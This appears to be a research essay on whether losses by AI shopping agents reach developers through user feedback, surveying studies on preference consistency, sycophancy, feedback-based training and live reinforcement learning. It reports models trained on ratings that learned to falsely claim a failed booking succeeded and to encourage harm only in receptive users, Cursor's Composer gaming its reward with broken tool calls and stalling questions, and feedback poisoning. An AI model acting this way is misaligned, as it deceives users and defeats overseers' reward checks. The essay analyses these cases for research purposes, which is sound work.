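Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models are more consistent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), an overview of AI shopping agents, cites work in which larger and newer models had more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found that one small model accounted for 7 of the 11 transitivity violations. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar dispute a 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge as models grow. They wrote 100 "ladders," each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least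 to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

On average, 59.5 percent of the comparisons met this standard, ranging from 10.1 percent for a model that had only been pretrained to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 percent. The models could tell which versions were better, since they agreed with the intended order about 97 percent of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly. But the standard is strict enough that a model fails if it chooses one version 50 percent of the time and the next 48 percent, a dip too small for a seller to use. The results are therefore better evidence against the claim about scale than evidence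 that cycles are frequent.

Reasoning before answering often makes a model's choices more consistent, but developers can't count on it. In that study, it raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the smallest going from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. In the portfolio study, asking four small open models to explain their reasoning first increased the effect of position in all of them, even relative to the weight they gave to return.

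Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those answers could guarantee. In one example, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined one guarantees about 1.1 cents. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Nobody could trade on the forecasts, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than actual losses.

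Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to their questions to the most consistent model. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" caused one of the largest increases in inconsistency, and a mention of having had coffee that morning also caused a significant increase. This is some evidence that a friendly remark can disturb a model's judgments without changing what it values. Asking about all 14 ranges in a single question brought the inconsistency close to zero, but a seller has no reason to present related questions together.

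A change in wording can also change the choice itself. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but moved toward maximizing their own payoff when the researchers masked the social context. This shift might be an inconsistency, or the models might have a preference for fairness that applies only when another person seems to be involved.

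### Money pumps outside the laboratory

A search of research papers and the web, though not of news reports, found no account of anyone running a true money pump against an AI system in live use. The closest examples come from laboratory work by Chadwick and colleagues, who built Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025, as Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality*.

Cycles may be rare among things that people buy and sell, as the portfolio results suggest, but that wouldn't protect a widely used agent for long. If 1 percent of suitable triples form a cycle, a seller would need to try about 100 triples, or 300 comparisons, to find one. A seller with access to the same model could do this privately and cheaply. A bigger obstacle is that the agent's preference at each step has to be strong enough that it will pay to trade.

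Sellers may also have easier ways to make money. A money pump needs several trades in a row, but a shopping agent often buys only once. A seller who controls the order of the options or the units of the price can profit from that one sale. AI sellers may not yet be skilled enough to do more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Training could change that. In *EvoEmo*'s simulations (2025), selling agents optimized for price came to use manipulative emotional tactics, which the paper attributes partly to buyers not being perfectly rational.

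Pumps might also happen without anyone noticing, especially if several sellers each make one of the swaps. But a completed cycle leaves an unusually clear trace, because the account shows the same phone plan and less money. A loss caused by menu order is harder to notice, because the customer ends up with a plan that a sensible person might have chosen. The lack of reports is therefore modest evidence that completed money pumps are rare in use, but hardly any evidence about losses from presentation, which the measurements suggest are more common.

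## Whether a loss is reported, and reported as a loss

After the shopping agent has switched through its three phone plans, its principal is back on the original plan with $3 less. For the developer to learn of this, someone has to check the account, recognize the $3 as a loss and report it. The argument's second and third premises assume that this happens, but whether it does depends largely on who creates the record.

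### Who loses, who gains and who rates

When an AI agent makes a deal, the principal bears any loss, the counterparty may gain from it, and the developer trains the next version on whatever records the deal leaves. In the phone-plan case, the principal has the most reason to complain but probably never saw the conversation, since people delegate such conversations to avoid them. The seller saw the whole conversation but has no reason to complain, and the developer has at most a transcript.

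Chat products usually collect ratings from the person in the conversation, who isn't always the principal. Someone using a personal assistant is its principal, but someone talking to the phone company's sales agent is its counterparty, and even an honest rating from them isn't made on the company's behalf. A customer who compliments that agent into a $5 discount may well press thumbs-up, so the company's loss is recorded as a success. Training on that rating makes the agent more likely to give the discount again. A customer whom the agent politely refused might press thumbs-down, and training on that rating would make refusals less likely.

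The company could report the discounts itself, but it would have to find them first, and it may see only slightly lower revenue. When agents act for both sides of a deal, no person is in the conversation to rate it, so any report has to come later, from principals who see only the result.

### Losses that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what such principals notice. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend and haggled with the others on Slack without consulting the person it represented.

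Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had completed a survey about the results.

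Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them. Across all four markets, Opus's estimated advantage was $2.68 as a seller and $2.45 as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the four-market estimate may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, because people were randomly assigned a model but the deals that took place weren't random.

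Participants' survey answers barely reflected any of this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

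The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. A standard test would have ruled out chance only if at least 20 of the 28 had favored Opus, and even if 70 percent of people truly preferred the Opus result, a sample of this size would reach 20 only about half the time. Complaints in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average fairness score. But the satisfaction scores don't have that problem, and the participants had an advantage because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets, while an ordinary customer with one agent would see only one price.

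Project Deal tested bargaining ability rather than consistency. An agent that sells a bike for $38 may still rank $65 above $38 and just negotiate badly. The experiment shows that a loss can go unnoticed, whatever caused it. This applies most directly to losses from menu order or from the units of a price. A completed circle of phone plans is more like the case of the participant whose agent bought the exact model of snowboard they already owned.

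Anthropic found the price gap by assigning models at random and comparing transactions, so no participant had to report it. A developer that has the prices can find unnoticed losses the same way.

### Praise from the person who loses

People sometimes rate a loss favorably. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which the assistant agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy or wrote word-for-word messages for the user to send to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

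The same was true where the transcript showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only where users had acted on the assistant's words, or adopted its value judgments, in ways that didn't fit their own values. Those conversations often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me." This suggests that users give lower ratings once they recognize a harm. But the method partly builds in this pattern, because Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases. They also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

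A developer's reward model may not make up for such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The rate of disempowering answers changed little as a result.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that trained small open models directly on such approval, using ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them, falsely, that the booking had succeeded, and they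 praised it.

In a setting modeled on therapy, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior. The assistant learned to recognize those users and encourage their harmful behavior, while it behaved properly with the rest. A high average share of correct ratings is therefore little protection, because the policy gradient treats each situation separately, and what users reveal about themselves is part of the situation. If 98 percent of users rate accurately, the developer's data look reliable overall, but nearly every rating may be wrong in the conversations where the harm occurs. Sellers who praise a shopping agent for accepting their swaps could have the same effect, because their ratings would be concentrated in the conversations with swaps.

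Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. These were small models, and the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this kind of behavior, but it doesn't measure how often ratings from real users would do so.

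### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

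OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because their measures included thumbs ratings, and whatever made the update sycophantic was also likely to improve those ratings.

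The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first statement on April 29, after what VentureBeat (2025) described as widespread reports of excessive flattery.

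Users helped OpenAI correct this quickly, since it was monitoring their feedback over the weekend. But OpenAI made the correction by withdrawing the model after people had interpreted the complaints, whereas the automatic use of ratings had probably made the fault worse. Scale also helped, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many of them saw the same behavior within days. If an agent's circular preferences cost a few hundred customers $3 each, on different dates and with different sellers, the fault would be much easier to miss.

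OpenAI's update changed several things at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. A Meta experiment comes closer to doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when people would attach a heart emoji to a response from the Meta AI chatbot, which they did for about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them than the version that gave them no weight.

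That version also scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness. It used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its responses, up from 0.7 percent, and sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who hadn't finished. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

The experiment's reward model treated every message without a heart as a negative example, so in data of this kind an interaction that lost a customer $3 looks the same as an ordinary one. The model also sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. This matters for a shopping agent, which has to refuse a swap to escape the phone-plan circle.

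OpenAI has since changed both its training and its release process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback to care more about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it also tracked whether they returned over days, weeks and months.

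Return visits may measure much the same thing as users' immediate reactions. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. If that holds elsewhere, a model that pleases people in the moment could also get more return visits.

The change with the clearest measured result was to train against sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes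 an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

The problem persists in the industry. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study that found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

OpenAI made this progress by identifying sycophancy as a fault and grading for it, so training no longer depended on users to recognize flattery. A developer could grade for inconsistent choices in the same way, but someone would first have to decide that they were a fault worth measuring. Public complaints had already settled that question for sycophancy.

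### Noisy reports and false ones

A written complaint carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users write many of them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on an earlier answer, for instance by rephrasing the request or pointing out a mistake. Little of this feedback was praise, and in one of the two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to get the model to produce harmful material and praised it when it complied.

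Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from the original request alone, and then trained two small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on a test with short questions but lowered them in all four on a test with longer, harder ones. The complaints were also difficult to find. An inexpensive language model detected only 36 percent of the feedback when it had to label whole conversations.

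Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the evaluations are at fault. They asked a larger and a smaller model to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, the larger model resolved the user's complaint 89 percent of the time with the feedback and 70 percent without it, and the smaller model did so 53 percent of the time with it and 26 percent without it. They then asked a strong language model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had resolved the complaint. It chose that revision in 34 percent of the larger model's cases and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

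These figures are uncertain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether a complaint had been resolved. Agreement was much higher on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and feedback helped there too, though the judge did better. The result matters for the phone plans because developers often use language models as judges. A customer might write that the agent had moved them from plan A back to plan A and charged them $3. That report would be more useful than a great many ratings, but it could be lost if a judge compared possible replies to the second offer and preferred the more obliging one.

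Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest reflected personal preference, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan. Reports about phone plans would have the same problem. One customer may complain that the agent chose the expensive plan, and another that it chose the cheap one. A developer that trained on both complaints without telling the customers apart could give the agent the kind of contradiction the developer was trying to remove.

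Other reports may be deliberately false. In experiments with small open models, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could plant lasting false content in a model trained on them, without noticeably reducing its general abilities. They didn't test whether this works when a company screens its feedback, and they call for more caution with unfiltered feedback. A seller who profits from an agent's circular preferences would have a clear motive to send such ratings.

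### Records of what happened to the principal

A defender of the argument can reply that developers don't have to rely on anyone's opinion. A $3 loss lowers an account balance whether or not the customer notices, and compliments don't change the balance. Refunds, canceled orders and whether a programmer keeps or deletes code also reflect the principal's outcome more than how pleasant the conversation was.

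Such records would be nearly ideal for detecting the phone-plan circle. A developer with access to customers' accounts could search for people who had paid switching fees and ended up on the plan they started with. This would find every completed circle, even if no customer complained. To train on these cases, the developer would have to score each series of swaps as a whole.

Companies can also use records of outcomes to detect losses too small for any customer to notice. Suppose a company gives two groups of customers different versions of an agent, and one version costs each customer $3 more on average. If spending otherwise has a standard deviation of $20, the company would need about 700 customers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This works only for common losses. If exploitation occurred in one conversation in 200,000, as in the earlier invented example,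 a $3 loss would average 0.0015 cents per conversation, which is too little for any practical comparison of averages to detect. The developer would have to search for the pattern of exploitation directly.

Useful outcome signals exist mainly where the company that runs the agent also sees the result. Coding is the clearest case, because a tool can check whether a program passes its tests and whether the user keeps it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor already bases training rewards on what users do with its edits. OpenAI trains the part of GPT-5 that chooses between a fast model and a slower one partly on measured correctness and on when users switch models themselves. A retailer with its own sales agent has its sales figures, and Anthropic had the prices in Project Deal because it ran the market. But when a general-purpose assistant helps someone choose a phone plan, its developer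 may have only the conversation, because the bank has the payment records and the phone company has the contract.

These signals are imperfect even where they exist. Customers ask for refunds only when they notice a problem, and programmers keep code whose errors they haven't found. The choice of measure matters too. The two simulated coffee roasters met their revenue targets by selling beans to each other, but equal payments in each direction would have left their bank balances unchanged. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with a product, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions. A monthly bill that reflects dozens of an agent's choices raises a similar difficulty.

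Losses from presentation are the hardest to find this way. The shopping agent might pick plan A over plan B only because the seller listed A first. Whether that is a loss depends on which plan the principal prefers, and bank statements don't record that. The developer could ask the principal, or show the agent the same two plans in the opposite order and see whether its choice changes.

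## Learning from live use

Exploited conversations reach a model's weights fastest through live reinforcement learning, in which a developer repeatedly updates the model using rewards computed from real users' interactions with it. The coding-tool company Cursor has described how it does this for Composer, its model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on request. If the developer of the shopping agent ran a similar system, a $3 loss on Monday morning could in principle affect the version that customers use that afternoon.

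### A new version every five hours

Most of Composer's training still happens before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions that match the real product as closely as possible. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor added live training because a simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer fairly well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. A simulation would probably also leave out a seller who works out an agent's circular preferences.

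Each cycle of live training has five steps.

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, and records how users respond to it.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions. One of these, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
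5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

The speed matters because the policy gradient depends on the model's current behavior. Data from an earlier checkpoint shows how to improve that checkpoint. Suppose an old version asked needless questions in 40 percent of sessions and the latest one does so in 10 percent. The old sessions contain four times too many of these questions, so training on them would keep pushing the rate down, perhaps until the model stopped asking even when it should. Jackson and colleagues warn of this kind of overshoot. A short cycle lets them train almost entirely on "on-policy" data, meaning data from the model they are updating.

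Even on-policy rewards are noisy, because users keep, delete and complain about code for many reasons besides its quality. If users accept one style of answer 51 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the second style will still have the higher acceptance rate more than 40 percent of the time in samples of 100 answers each. With 10,000 answers each, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Cursor therefore needs large batches to make progress, and only a heavily used product can supply them every few hours.

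In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the codebase. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. Cursor doesn't give the size of the test. The first two measures probably resemble the rewards used in training, so their improvement is better evidence that training increased those rewards than that it improved the code.

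Cursor first used the method on a simpler product. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, illustrate its reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

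0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected.

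### How Composer gamed the reward

Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

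This could happen even though discarded examples contribute nothing to the policy gradient, because the probabilities of a model's possible actions must add up to one. Training on failed attempts made real attempts less likely, and nothing made broken calls less likely, so broken calls gained probability. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower it. The Tab reward also favors holding back when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted, as Cursor intended. A suggestion with a 10 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, while showing nothing earns 0. For Composer, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits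 would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. Its engineers noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until the behavior stabilized.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The second claim is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for clarifying questions, which a user may answer without complaining.

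In both cases, training had produced the fault and could remove it only after engineers changed the reward. Cursor's staff make similar corrections in simulated training. They noticed, for example, that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and they sometimes add rewards to discourage such habits. As with sycophancy in ChatGPT, people had to recognize each fault before training could correct it.

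### The phone plans in a five-hour loop

Live training would handle some versions of the phone-plan case well. Suppose a seller leads the agent through all three swaps in one conversation, and the principal sees the charges within minutes and complains. The developer can give the whole series of swaps a negative reward, and an updated agent that is less likely to accept them could be in use that evening.

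Rare losses are harder to learn from. In the earlier invented example, 5,000 of a billion conversations ended in exploitation, so a batch of a million would contain five. Suppose the developer counts all five as losses and each pushes the agent's willingness to swap down by one unit, while every other conversation pushes it up or down by one unit at random. The random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 units, up or down. After n batches, the exploited cases contribute 5n units and the random pushes about 1,000√n, so the two are equal only after 40,000 batches. At five hours a batch, that takes almost 23 years.

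This exaggerates the noise, because most conversations have little to do with phone plans. If only 1 percent of them affected the relevant weights, the signal would equal the noise after 400 batches, or about 12 weeks. A seller might also automate the trick. If it reached all 100,000 exposed conversations, each batch would contain 100 cases, and the signal would equal even the original amount of noise after 100 batches, or three weeks. A live loop is therefore much better at correcting widespread exploitation than occasional exploitation.

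Live feedback can also arrive too late to train the current model. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a phone customer might not see the charges until the monthly bill arrives. Before then, the agent might report that it had switched them to a plan costing $10 a month less, and the customer might thank it. If the developer counts only the first hour, the thanks count as a reward and the later loss never enters the data. If the developer waits 30 days for the bill while releasing a new version every five hours, the data will come from a model that is 144 versions old.

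Cursor expects a milder form of this problem as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will become less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Feedback of this kind would suit the phone plans.

A shopping agent could also learn a behavior similar to Composer's questions. If the reward penalized bad swaps but ignored undecided offers, the agent might refer every offer to its principal. This would stop the seller from making money, but the principal would have to do the shopping.

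### Learning from messages, experience and edits

Cursor's system reduces each interaction to a reward. Several research methods try to preserve more of the information in users' responses.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's response and o the user's follow-up. After the follow-up arrives, the same model goes back over its response with o added to its input. Each token yᵢ then receives the score

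Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The score is positive if the follow-up makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The score then serves as Ψ in the ordinary policy-gradient update. If the shopping agent's acceptance had a probability of 0.9 without the customer's complaint and 0.2 with it, the score would be about −1.5, and the update would make acceptance less likely even when no complaint was present.

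After training on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback, an open model with 8 billion parameters improved from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a comparison of response quality. Its performance on the other benchmarks did not decline. Training on unfiltered conversations produced smaller gains, and the model's score on hard math and coding prompts fell slightly. Follow-ups unrelated to the response had little effect because they produced scores near zero.

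Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method implicitly maximizes the hidden reward of the person in the conversation. When the shopping agent talks to a seller, this means training favors the seller's interests. If the seller says "great choice" each time the agent accepts a swap, the agent could become more likely to accept the next one. The researchers warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, though they suggest that adding instructions alongside the follow-up might help the model interpret it.

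Another difficulty is deciding how widely a complaint should apply. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into separate points and have the model sort them into three groups: requirements for any valid answer, preferences that suit only certain cases, and points that offer nothing reliable to learn. They train a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on the first group, so that those corrections become default behavior. A second adapter learns from the preferences and suggests changes only where they seem to apply. "You charged me $3 to end up where I started" would belong to the first group, and "I'd rather have the cheaper plan" to the second.

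In real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model put about 19 percent of the points in the first group and 43 percent in the second. With simulated users, the full method raised the model's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on whole messages. Real feedback helped less. A separate model judged the first feedback on each task fully usable in 97 percent of the simulated tasks but only 50 percent of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a deployed system would learn.

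A model can also learn from experience without any user feedback. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play two simple grid games without being given the rules. After a set of games, the model read the records and wrote general lessons about how to win. The researchers then trained it to respond without the lessons as it would with them, which moved the lessons into its weights. They repeated the process with the improved model.

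In the first round of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5 percent of games before training and 21.4 percent after training on the lessons. When it trained on the raw records instead, it won 7.8 percent. Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own games. On the other game, a smaller model won 31.1 percent of games with its own lessons and 22.7 percent with lessons from a larger model.

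This approach seems to suit circular preferences better than rewards for single swaps do, because the model reviews a series of events before it draws a lesson. After reviewing all three swaps, it might conclude that it should compare its final plan with its first one. But in the games, the model was told when a move had failed. A phone seller wouldn't tell it that the customer had lost $3, so the model would have to work this out from the charges.

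The fourth method treats a user's final version as the correct answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to CodeBuddy, a coding tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used each day. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text before and after the suggestion. It waits until the programmer has moved on, then extracts the code now between those two passages. Another model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and filters remove unsafe or inconsistent examples. The researchers then train the tool's model to produce the trimmed code in the remaining examples.

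With 50,000 such examples and five months of improvements to the process, users accepted 35.7 percent of suggestions, up from 25.7. External users, whose edits weren't used for training, accepted 37.6 percent, up from 25.0. The researchers also had to limit how many examples taught the model to suggest nothing, because too many made it overly cautious. They note that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise, and that for tasks lasting days or weeks it is hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the result. A phone customer who cancels the last swap provides a similar correction. If the customer never notices the circle, the agent's mistake stays in place and looks like the right answer.

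### Who updates weights from live use

Few developers have publicly described production systems that learn this way. Besides Cursor, the clearest example is Tencent, which deployed the CodeBuddy model but trained it on collected examples rather than through a continuous loop of rewards. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers other developers open-source software for a loop like Tab's. The loop updates the model using accepted and rejected suggestions and runs an A/B test before full release.

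These are all coding tools, where users respond quickly and often check the result. Other companies may train on live use without saying so, but as of December 2026 there is little public evidence that developers of general-purpose or shopping agents update weights every few hours. A five-hour loop therefore remains hypothetical for the phone plans.

### Forgetting and decay

Frequent updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting. One hoped-for way to avoid this is to train on the model's own responses, known as on-policy data. Hou and colleagues describe such data as structurally suited to limiting forgetting, because the model already tends to give these responses, so learning from them is less likely to move it far from its earlier behavior.

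Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that on-policy data isn't enough. They trained a model on math, science, tool use and coding in turn, using two on-policy methods. One was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several complete answers to the same problem and favors the better ones. The other was self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model supplies a target for every token.

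Self-distillation learned faster at first, scoring 56 percent on the math test after the first stage against 45 percent for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its scores had fallen to 34 percent on math and 10 percent on tool use, while GRPO finished above the original model in every category. A version of self-distillation that continually blended the model's new weights into its teacher scored almost zero after the third stage. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which the teacher picks up the model's errors and the model is then trained on them.

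When the researchers trained on a single subject, performance fell most on tasks moderately similar to it. Performance usually improved on very similar tasks and was mostly unharmed on very different ones. If the same holds for shopping agents, a correction about phone swaps might help an agent with similar offers and leave its poetry unaffected, but harm its judgment about hotel upgrades, where paying to switch is sometimes right.

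*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reported better results for self-distillation. It compared eight ways of updating a model and found that distillation methods accumulated knowledge fairly steadily across unrelated tasks but struggled to replace outdated facts. GRPO was best at replacing facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and implemented one method differently under the same name. Correcting a circular preference is probably more like replacing a fact than adding a skill, since the agent has to give up something it already does. That would favor reinforcement learning, but the rewards from live use are noisy.

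*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest test of learning on the job. It used small models as assistants for simulated users and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Some of the 127 runs lasted a simulated year. In most runs, the assistant shopped in an online store and was scored out of 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests.

When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 on day 14. In year-long runs where the model judged its own work and also received the user's comments, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

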